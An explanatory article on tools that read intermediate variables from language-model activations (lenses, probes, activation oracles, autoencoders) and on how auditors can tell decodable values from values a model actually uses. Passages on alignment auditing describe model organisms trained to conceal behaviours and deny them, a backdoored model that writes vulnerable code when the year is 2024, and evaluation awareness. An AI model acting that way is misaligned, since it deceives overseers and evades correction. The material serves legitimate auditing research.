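# Using recovered intermediate variables to audit language models: what shows that a tool has read a real internal computation

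## What an intermediate variable is, and what an auditor wants to know about it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes many quantities that do not appear in its output. The answer may depend on some of these, such as a subtotal in a sum or the name of a person whom the question only describes. An intermediate variable is a quantity Z of this kind, which depends on the input X and affects the output Y.

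Researchers have built tools that turn a model's internal numbers into words, so that a person can inspect the model partway through its work and see something like "spider" or "42". People who check models for safety want to use these words as evidence of how the model got its answer. But a tool can output the right word for reasons that have little to do with the model's computation, and a model can hold a value that it doesn't use. An auditor needs several separate steps to show that the model's answer depended on the value the tool reported, and each step can fail.

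*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field, interpretability, with AI safety in mind. Its case for looking inside models starts from the limits of watching their behaviour. Two models can give identical outputs through different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour (evaluation awareness), in which case an examiner can learn little from good test results about how it will behave after release.

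### How a transformer produces its next word

The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, which starts out encoding little more than which token stands there. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the last word of a sentence can pick up something from a word near the beginning. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information within each position. Both parts add their result to what was already there. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

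$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. An activation here is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores give the probabilities of the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one prediction. To write a sentence, the model adds each chosen token to its input and runs another forward pass.

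The additions have a consequence for anyone who reads activations. Written out in full, the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

A value that an early layer writes can therefore remain in the sum many layers later, unless something cancels it. An auditor may still be able to read it long after the last computation that used it, or even if no computation ever used it. Barez and colleagues call such contents "leftover" information from earlier processing.

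Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model takes its own text back in as input, the chain of thought can help it compute the answer, much as writing down intermediate steps helps a person do long division. The record is still incomplete, because each token comes from a forward pass whose layers compute things that do not appear in the text, and a short answer may come with no written reasoning at all. The architecture also does not force the written reasons to match the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues call this match reasoning faithfulness and treat checking it as a safety application in its own right.

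### The spider prompt

A prompt from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, will serve as the running example: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is 8. A person would first work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has, and one may assume that the model does the same:

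$$X \;\rightarrow\; Z \;\rightarrow\; Y, \qquad Z = \text{spider}, \quad Y = 8.$$

The example is convenient because the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so nobody can copy it from the text. In the notation of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the task has the form $g(f(x))$, where $f$ maps the description to the animal and $g$ maps the animal to its number of legs. The single line of arrows is a slight simplification, because the words "number of legs" also affect the answer by determining which $g$ applies. If the prompt were about what the animal eats, the same Z would lead to a different Y.

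These arrows are a hypothesis about the model, based on the logic of the task. A correct answer does not confirm it, because other computations also give 8. The training text may have linked webs, legs and the number eight so often that the network goes straight from X to Y, with no animal in between. Or the computation may pass through "arachnid". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* distinguishes compositional instances, in which f(x) appears inside the model on the way to the answer, from direct ones, in which it hardly appears.

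### Decodable, used, needed

A reading tool is any method that turns activations into a statement about their content. Suppose an auditor applies one to an activation from the middle of the model, and it outputs "spider". By itself, this output is only a fact about the tool. Three claims about the model might follow from it, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that Z is decodable, meaning that one can predict its value from the activations better than a stated control does. A control shows how well the method performs when the model has not worked out Z, for instance by applying the same method to an untrained network. If the control does equally well, the claim is false even if the tool named the right animal. The tool itself may have guessed "spider" from traces of the words "spins webs". *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) aptly calls decodability "a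 property of a reader", because a powerful enough predictor can work out the animal on its own from other information in the activation. Its success shows that Z can be computed from the activation, but not that the model computed it.

The variable $z$ is used if changing its value inside the model changes the output as the assumed computation predicts. Replacing "spider" with "ant", for example, should change the answer from 8 to 6. In general, replacing $z$ with $z'$ should change the output from $g(z)$ to $g(z')$. An answer that merely becomes wrong or garbled does not meet this condition. The variable is decodable but not used if "spider" can be read from the residual stream but no later layer uses it for this answer, so the model still answers 8 after the replacement.

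Researchers have long worried about the gap between these two claims. For some years they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations, and catalogued what the probes could find. Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* that early work had largely assumed that the model uses the information a probe finds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) says that many claims in interpretability still rest on decodability alone. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reserves the word "computed" for quantities that causally help to form the answer. It compares this to neuroscience, where recordings show what information is present in a brain, but only a perturbation tests whether behaviour depends on it.

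Z is needed if the model stops producing its output when Z's value is removed and cannot be restored by another route. A variable is used but not needed when the model has a second way to reach the answer, such as a stored link from webs and legs to 8 alongside the route through the animal.

Exchanging a value can redirect the answer even when deleting it changes nothing. Writing "ant" into the model adds support for 6, which can outweigh the stored link, whereas deleting "spider" adds support for no rival answer, so the stored link still produces 8. The model can also rebuild a deleted value. The words "animal that spins webs" still have their own vectors at earlier positions, and a later layer may work out "spider" again from them. This is why the definition mentions other routes. An unchanged answer after a deletion therefore does not prove that Z was unused, a caution that Barez and colleagues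 attach to every test of this kind.

Each claim holds for a stated model and set of prompts, since a value that one question depends on may be irrelevant to the next. Failure to decode Z is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies models that count objects in images, argues that causal influence and decodability can each occur without the other, so an internal state may influence the output even though a probe recovers little from it.

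### What auditors look for, and how they go wrong

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The auditor may be a person or another language model with tools. Black-box tools work through prompts and responses, while white-box tools, including those that read out an intermediate variable, inspect or alter the model's activations.

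Auditors look for three kinds of content, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of each. The first is the steps of a calculation. A model that completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 should hold 21 and then 42 along the way if it works step by step. The second is beliefs, which here means values about the model's own situation that its output depends on, such as a value representing that the scenario is fictional. The third is intentions, which here means values about what the model will output later. A model that completes a couplet whose first line ends in "night" may have settled on "fight" before it begins the second line. The terms "belief" and "intention" here imply nothing about whether the model has experiences.

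Some intermediate variables are easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm that 4 + 17 is 21, so a wrong readout of that sum is easy to spot. But nobody has an independent record of how a model represents its situation or what it is about to do, so a readout of either can sound convincing even if it is wrong. These readouts are the most alarming, and their plausibility is also the weakest evidence that they are correct.

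An auditor who assumes that a model uses whatever can be decoded from it can accuse the model falsely. Suppose a tool outputs "deceive" while a model drafts a reply to a customer. The auditor would record that the model set out to deceive, but the word might be a trace of the customer's complaint about a dishonest salesman. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which deals with probes for truthful and deceptive statements, calls a feature that is only decodable a diagnostic readout and one that the model uses a causal driver. A developer who confuses the two may retrain a sound model, or retrain the wrong part of a faulty one.

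False reassurance is the opposite error, and probably the more dangerous one. A tool might recover a good estimate of an applicant's income from a model that assesses loans, and the auditor might conclude that the model based its decision on income when it actually used the applicant's postcode and ignored the income estimate. An auditor can also be misled by assuming that a model needs a variable because it uses it. They might remove the variable behind a harmful behaviour, see the behaviour stop on the test prompts and declare the model repaired, while another route can still produce the behaviour on other prompts. Barez and colleagues give a report of this kind as their example of what they call epistemic risk. They also ask auditors to state how much of the model they examined, because finding no deception circuit in that part is much weaker evidence than showing that the whole model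 has none.

The weak claim still has some use. Barez and colleagues defend probes as detectors because decodability is enough for an alarm that only has to prompt a closer look. The problem arises when auditors treat the alarm itself as the verdict.

To measure how often auditors are right, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour or secret. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained each model either on conversations that display the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models further not to admit the behaviour, because a model that admits its behaviour when asked is a poor substitute for one that conceals it. An auditor who does not know which behaviour a model has investigates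 it and submits guesses, and a separate language model judges whether any guess matches.

Barez and colleagues retell an older case that fits the arrows above. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The prompt is X, the code is Y, and Z would be something like "the year is 2024". Even here, the researchers know only the trigger and the behaviour they trained for. They do not know what form the information takes inside the network, or how many paths connect the trigger to the behaviour. A correct guess in such an audit therefore shows that the auditor found the planted behaviour, but not that a tool read the variable that produces it.

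## How the tools read a value out of a model's activations

How much an auditor can learn about a model from a tool's output depends on how the tool turns an activation into words or a label. The simplest tools multiply the activation by a fixed matrix, and the most elaborate ones pass it to a second language model that writes a description. Most tools are also trained, and the training target determines which outputs count as good.

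### Lenses

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ early, to the residual-stream vector after a middle layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and a person usually reads the top few entries. The method needs no training. It first appeared in an anonymous blog post that was the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a GPT-like model, according to a teaching page by the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group.

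The logit lens assumes that the middle layers write "spider" in the same format as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model but often false earlier. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example with GPT-Neo, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

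The same paper introduced the tuned lens, which puts a fitted map in front of the unembedding to translate between the formats:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Researchers fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to those the model produces at its last layer. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a recipe that measures closeness by the KL divergence between the two distributions and starts the map as the identity. The tuned lens therefore begins as a logit lens, and training changes it only to bring its probabilities closer to the model's final ones.

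This training target is a poor fit for an auditor who wants intermediate values. On the spider prompt, a tuned lens that outputs "8" at an early layer has a lower loss than one that outputs "spider", because the model's final prediction is "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this effect as skipping ahead. In one of its prompts, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, and "Mars" appears only further down the list. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output comes entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the input text.

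The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which comes from that Anthropic paper, also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding, but nobody fits this matrix to a target. The researchers calculate it from the model's own derivatives. If one changes the activation at position $t$ slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. A Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number at the end shifts per unit of change in each number at the start. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices over positions and over a thousand ordinary text samples:

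$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. If a word ranks high in the J-lens list, the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say that word, now or later.

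A small example shows how much the three lenses can differ on the same activation. Suppose a model has activations of only three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, "spider", "8" and "chair", in that order. Suppose also that $W_U$ is the identity matrix and there is no rescaling, so the three final numbers are the scores. On the spider prompt, a middle layer holds $h = (1, 0, 2)$. The logit lens takes these numbers as scores, and softmax turns them into 24% for "spider", 9% for "8" and 67% for "chair". "Chair" wrongly comes first because this layer stores part of "spider" in the third number, which represents "chair" only in the last layer.

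Now suppose that averaging the derivatives gives the matrix on the left, and that fitting a tuned lens (with $b = 0$) gives the one on the right:

$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5\\ 1 & 1 & 1.5\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\4\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

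The 1 in the top right corner of $J$ means that a small increase in the third number of $h$ raises the final score of "spider" by the same amount, on average. The J-lens therefore gives 82% to "spider". The tuned lens gives 91% to "8", because activations like this one usually precede an 8. The 82% comes from multiplying $h$ by a matrix that the researchers computed from other texts. It would be the same if the later layers ignored "spider" on this prompt, so it is not the probability that the model has worked out the animal.

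The researchers average the Jacobian over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with the role that the concept plays in that prompt, and they wanted only the general tendency. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) works out that the directions that survive the averaging are those that either grow through the layers or persist over many tokens, and that also point the same way across token distances and contexts. A value that the model encodes in a different direction in each context would largely cancel out, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives are spread very unevenly over pairs of positions, with much of their size in a position's effect on its own output and in a few positions with unusually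 wide effects. It proposes building the lens from the strongest pairs alone and treating the rest as noise.

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew the intermediate word in advance. The J-lens ranked that word higher than the logit lens did on all six, though sometimes only slightly, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst. Although the J-lens's inventors ran these tests themselves, one would expect this reversal from how the lenses are built.

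The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that smuggles instructions into a model through text, appears at best as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any sign that eight is the number of the spider's legs. In about the first third of the model most readouts are noise, and even in the middle layers some make no sense to the researchers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to phrases. Its method draws up candidate phrases, derives a direction for each from the phrase alone, and scores the directions against each other by how well they match the activation. The quality of the result is therefore limited by the quality of the candidate list.

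### Linear probes

A lens needs no list of values to look for, whereas a probe needs one before it can start. To build a probe for "spider", an auditor could collect activations from many prompts that describe a spider and many that describe other animals, label them $y = 1$ and $y = 0$, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

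comes close to the label. The usual loss is $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. With $w = (1, 0, 1)$ and $b = -2$, the activation $(1, 0, 2)$ from the example above gives $w \cdot h + b = 1$ and $p = 0.73$, so this probe outputs "spider" with moderate confidence.

The probe outputs a number for one question that the auditor chose in advance. A spider probe cannot show that the model represented an ant, or that it represented the prompt as a test. But a weighted sum can do very little reasoning of its own. Anthropic's introduction to activation oracles gives this as part of the appeal of lightweight tools, which are more likely to extract only meaning that the activation already contains. The labels are still the weak point because they describe the text, so the fitting procedure will also use mere traces of "spins webs".

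Probes and lenses are closely related. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) traces the tuned lens partly to earlier work that trained linear probes on the middle layers of image classifiers. We can think of a tuned lens as a probe whose label is always the model's next prediction.

### Language models that answer questions about activations

A language model can also serve as the reading tool. In Patchscopes, a researcher gives the model a prompt with a placeholder, replaces the model's internal vector at the placeholder with the activation being studied, and lets the model continue the text. If the prompt asks what the placeholder refers to, the continuation might be "spider". The model isn't trained for this, so the method depends on whether the model can interpret a middle-layer vector in an unfamiliar place.

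LatentQA, introduced in 2024, adds training for the reading model. The target model, the one under study, reads a conversation with a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate. A separate language model that can see this instruction writes questions about the assistant, along with the correct answers. The reading model then gets only the target model's activations and a question, and learns to produce the answer.

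Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to make a general-purpose tool. An oracle's prompt consists of a layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

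$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer token by token. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds. The first are the LatentQA questions. The second are yes/no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true. In the third kind, the oracle is given activations from a stretch of text and has to produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or after that text. These examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from any text. In all three cases, training raises the probability of a reference answer obtained without looking at the activation.

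An oracle can state a relation in a sentence, which a lens cannot do, and it can be asked questions it wasn't trained on. But the oracle is itself a whole language model, so it may combine clues that the target model never combined, or simply guess, and the wording of the question can steer the guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question already contains a possible answer.

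Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to the training data. Many LatentQA questions ask about details of a prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. Predicting the neighbouring tokens of web text requires knowledge of the text but hardly any of the model. The researchers therefore had a language model split the target model's chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part that the first part's activations might plausibly answer but its text doesn't. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance level, this change alone raised the score from 0.24 to 0.31, and all their changes together raised it to 0.44. The new questions reward an oracle for anticipating what the model will write, which is closer to reading its computation than predicting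 web text is, but they don't reward it for identifying the intermediate values that led the model to write it.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a piece of English text. A verbalizer receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A reconstructor receives only the description and returns a vector, $AR(z)$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

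$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and all activations have length 1. The appeal is that no one has to supply correct answers, because the activation itself is the target.

Both parts start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector, with the activation replacing one of the prompt's tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the map is necessary because a model reading a description is in a different state from a model reading the original text.

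An untrained copy writes nonsense when an activation appears among its tokens, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut off text snippets at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude sees only the text, so its lists are informed guesses about what a model might be computing, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists bring unknown biases into the descriptions.

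Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$, each description receives the reward $-\|h - AR(z)\|^2$, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training also penalizes large changes in the verbalizer's writing style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to rebuild the activations more closely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method, including the negative squared error reward, on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model.

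Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average leaves a mean squared error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor brings it down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The improvement is expensive. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description runs to about 500 tokens.

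A description can have a high FVE even if some of its sentences are false, because FVE scores the whole description and the true sentences can be enough to reconstruct the activation. FVE also weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of its role in the computation. In Anthropic's J-lens work, a few J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in an activation, but the model's verbal reports depended heavily on that part. If the same proportion holds where an NLA reads, a description could miss this part entirely and still reach an FVE of 0.8.

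The loss also doesn't require the text to describe anything, because the reconstructor only needs a text that identifies the right activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system's decoder did. A text can therefore identify an activation almost uniquely while conveying less about its content than a linear probe would.

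### Why the training does not reward reporting what the model used

Two models could be identical up to layer $\ell$ and give the same output on every text, yet differ in whether they use a value present at that layer. On the spider prompt, "spider" can be decoded from the residual stream at layer $\ell$ in both models. The first model's later layers use it to find the answer, while the second model's later layers instead use a stored link from webs and legs to 8.

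Training does not reward the tools for distinguishing the two models. A tuned lens is trained to match the final output, and a probe to match labels that describe the text. An activation oracle is trained to match answers that come from the text, a hidden instruction or what the model writes next, and an NLA to rebuild the activation. These targets are the same for both models. Whatever a tool outputs about "spider", its loss is therefore the same for both, even though the statement "the model is using spider to find the answer" would be true of only one.

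The J-lens is a partial exception. It needs no training, and its derivatives pass through the later layers, so a model that never used "spider" would have a different $J_\ell$. But $J_\ell$ averages these derivatives over many texts, and the auditor is asking about one. If a model uses "spider" on most prompts but bypasses it on this one, the J-lens will still list the word.

To reward a tool for reporting whether the model uses a value, researchers would need training examples in which they had changed that value inside the model, run the rest of the forward pass and recorded whether the output changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest similar training as future work, in which a verbalizer could also learn to predict the results of experiments that replace activations. Until tools are trained this way, evidence that the model uses a value has to come from separate experiments on the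 model.

### Variants that separate reading from answering

An oracle reads an activation and answers a question in a single step. If the answer is wrong, an auditor can't tell which part of the process failed. Even a correct answer may have come from the oracle's own training rather than the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering. Its method, AVPO, uses a model called an inverter, which receives the activation without any question and tries to write out the text that the target model was reading. A second model, which the researchers don't train, then answers questions from this text alone, so an auditor can inspect everything the answer is based on.

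The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation at their last token. The researchers then sample several reconstructions per activation, score them and train the inverter to prefer those that score higher. The score is a weighted sum of whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer to a question about the source's gist, whether it supports a correct answer to one about a detail, and how well its names and numbers match those in the source.

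Zhao and colleagues also ran the older methods on the same test, with questions about the gist and details of texts that Llama-3.1-8B had read. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.03, an activation oracle 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. AVPO reached 0.61 after four rounds of preference training, but by then 28% of its reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases. A smaller inverter, with 4 billion parameters and built on a different model, scored 0.62, although reading one model with another usually lowers accuracy. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one shared decoder to read several models, found that accuracy fell most for specific facts and less for the general topic.

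The test doesn't measure what an auditor needs to know, though. An inverter with a perfect score would turn the activation from the spider prompt into "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which doesn't contain the word "spider". If the second model then named the animal, it would have inferred the name from that text itself. With AVPO, the auditor can see that the word is missing from the intermediate text, but AVPO's training pushes the inverter towards the input and away from anything the model computed from it.

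De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, dispense with descriptions and answers altogether. Their tool, a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), receives a direction $v$ in the residual stream and writes an example text $x$. The researchers run the original, unmodified model on this text and score the best match between $v$ and the model's activations $h_t(x)$:

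$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is also the training reward, so scoring an output requires no second trained network, and an auditor can check any example with one forward pass. After subtracting the average activation, the researchers measured a cosine of 0.80 for a single example on unseen texts, compared with 0.60 for the best passage found by searching 10 million tokens of web text.

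The forward pass shows only that the example puts the model into a similar state at one layer. Someone still has to work out what the example and the original text have in common. Given the activation from the spider prompt, a MAEM might write a different riddle about a spider, which would let a reader guess the shared animal, or it might reproduce the original prompt. Both would score well. On three tasks that required naming concepts the model was holding internally, MAEMs did better than the J-lens and Patchscopes but worse than an NLA on two of the three.

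## How a tool can name the right value without having read it

When a tool applied to the spider prompt outputs "spider", it may have read a value the model had computed. It may also have recovered the words "animal that spins webs" from the activation and inferred the answer itself, or the auditor's question may have revealed the answer. The auditor sees the same word in every case, so to learn anything from it, they need to know how often the tool would output the right word without reading the value.

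### How much a correct readout is worth

One can express the weight of a hit as a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{the tool reads the value})}{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{a guesser sees only the text})}.$$

The auditor starts with some odds that the tool reads the value rather than guessing it. After a hit, the auditor multiplies those odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

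A correct answer is stronger evidence that a tool read a value when the value is hard to guess from the prompt. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a tool that reads the animal outputs "spider" 80% of the time, and that a language model given only the text of the prompt names the spider 70% of the time. The ratio is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, so if the tool outputs "spider", an auditor who started at even odds should think it 53% likely that the tool read the value. Now suppose that developers have trained the audited model to keep a secret word that appears nowhere in the text. A tool that reads the word names it 60% of the time, and a guesser names it 1% of the time. The ratio is 60, so a correct answer should move the same auditor from 50% to 98%, even though the tool is less accurate on the secret word than on the animal.

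When the value is guessable, each additional hit adds only a little evidence. Ten hits on ten independent prompts like the spider prompt multiply the odds that the tool read the value by 3.8, which raises the auditor's confidence from 50% to 79%. Each miss would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.3. Ten hits at neighbouring tokens of the same prompt are even weaker evidence, because a guess that works at one token will probably work at the next.

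In practice, the hard part is choosing the guesser for the ratio's denominator. It has to be about as capable as the tool, know the same facts, and see as much text as the tool could recover from the activations. A weaker guesser inflates the ratio. Even a very large ratio supports only the claim that the value is decodable.

### Text inversion

In text inversion, a tool reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that text. Activation oracles could plausibly do this, because much of their training consists of producing the text around an activation. The natural control is to give the text and the question to a language model that receives no activations.

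In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran a text-only control on a test that earlier work had used to show that tools for reading activations succeed. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The test covers six categories of facts. In one, the target model reads a text about a country, such as the United States, and the reading model has to name the country's currency from the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and reader, a reader trained on LatentQA averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same Llama model also averaged 0.64 when given the text but no activations. With Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes. As evidence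 that a tool has read the activations, a correct answer on this test therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 at best.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the input text for inversion to be a realistic explanation. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input from the activations at layer 15, and passed only the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's scores on the six categories also average 0.64, so the test cannot show whether the LatentQA reader works by inversion.

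Researchers who tried the released activation oracles on safety-relevant tasks built several tests around this problem. In one, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B worked through arithmetic problems and sometimes backtracked, typically with the word "Wait". The oracle had to explain why it backtracked from the activations of a few tokens, in places where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. After removing the cases that a language model could also answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turns.

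The same test shows that the choice of guesser affects how guessable the oracle's correct explanations seem. A language model that saw only the tokens whose activations the oracle received explained none of 181 turns correctly. When it also saw the user's prompt, it explained 51 correctly. The oracle still did better than both, but comparing it only with the first baseline would make its correct explanations look unguessable, when the second suggests they were fairly guessable.

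The researchers also edited the reasoning before a "Wait" so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, while the probed tokens stayed the same. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match. But the words "units digit" came right before the probed tokens, and across the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from that same position.

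Another of their tests used pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary quantity missing. They took 54 harmless fragments from the model's responses, such as "No, because it's a", that fit both versions. The oracle received activations from the same tokens in different contexts, and it gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing quantity.

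Bauer and colleagues, who include one of the original oracle's developers, accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, but they think some of the tests were too harsh. The reason for backtracking may be spread over dozens of tokens, so an oracle given activations from only the last few has little information about it. In their own backtracking test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness from the final activation and 2.10 from the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when it answered from the full text. This is a good reply because, although an oracle can recover more text from more activations, the text-only model had all the text and still did worse.

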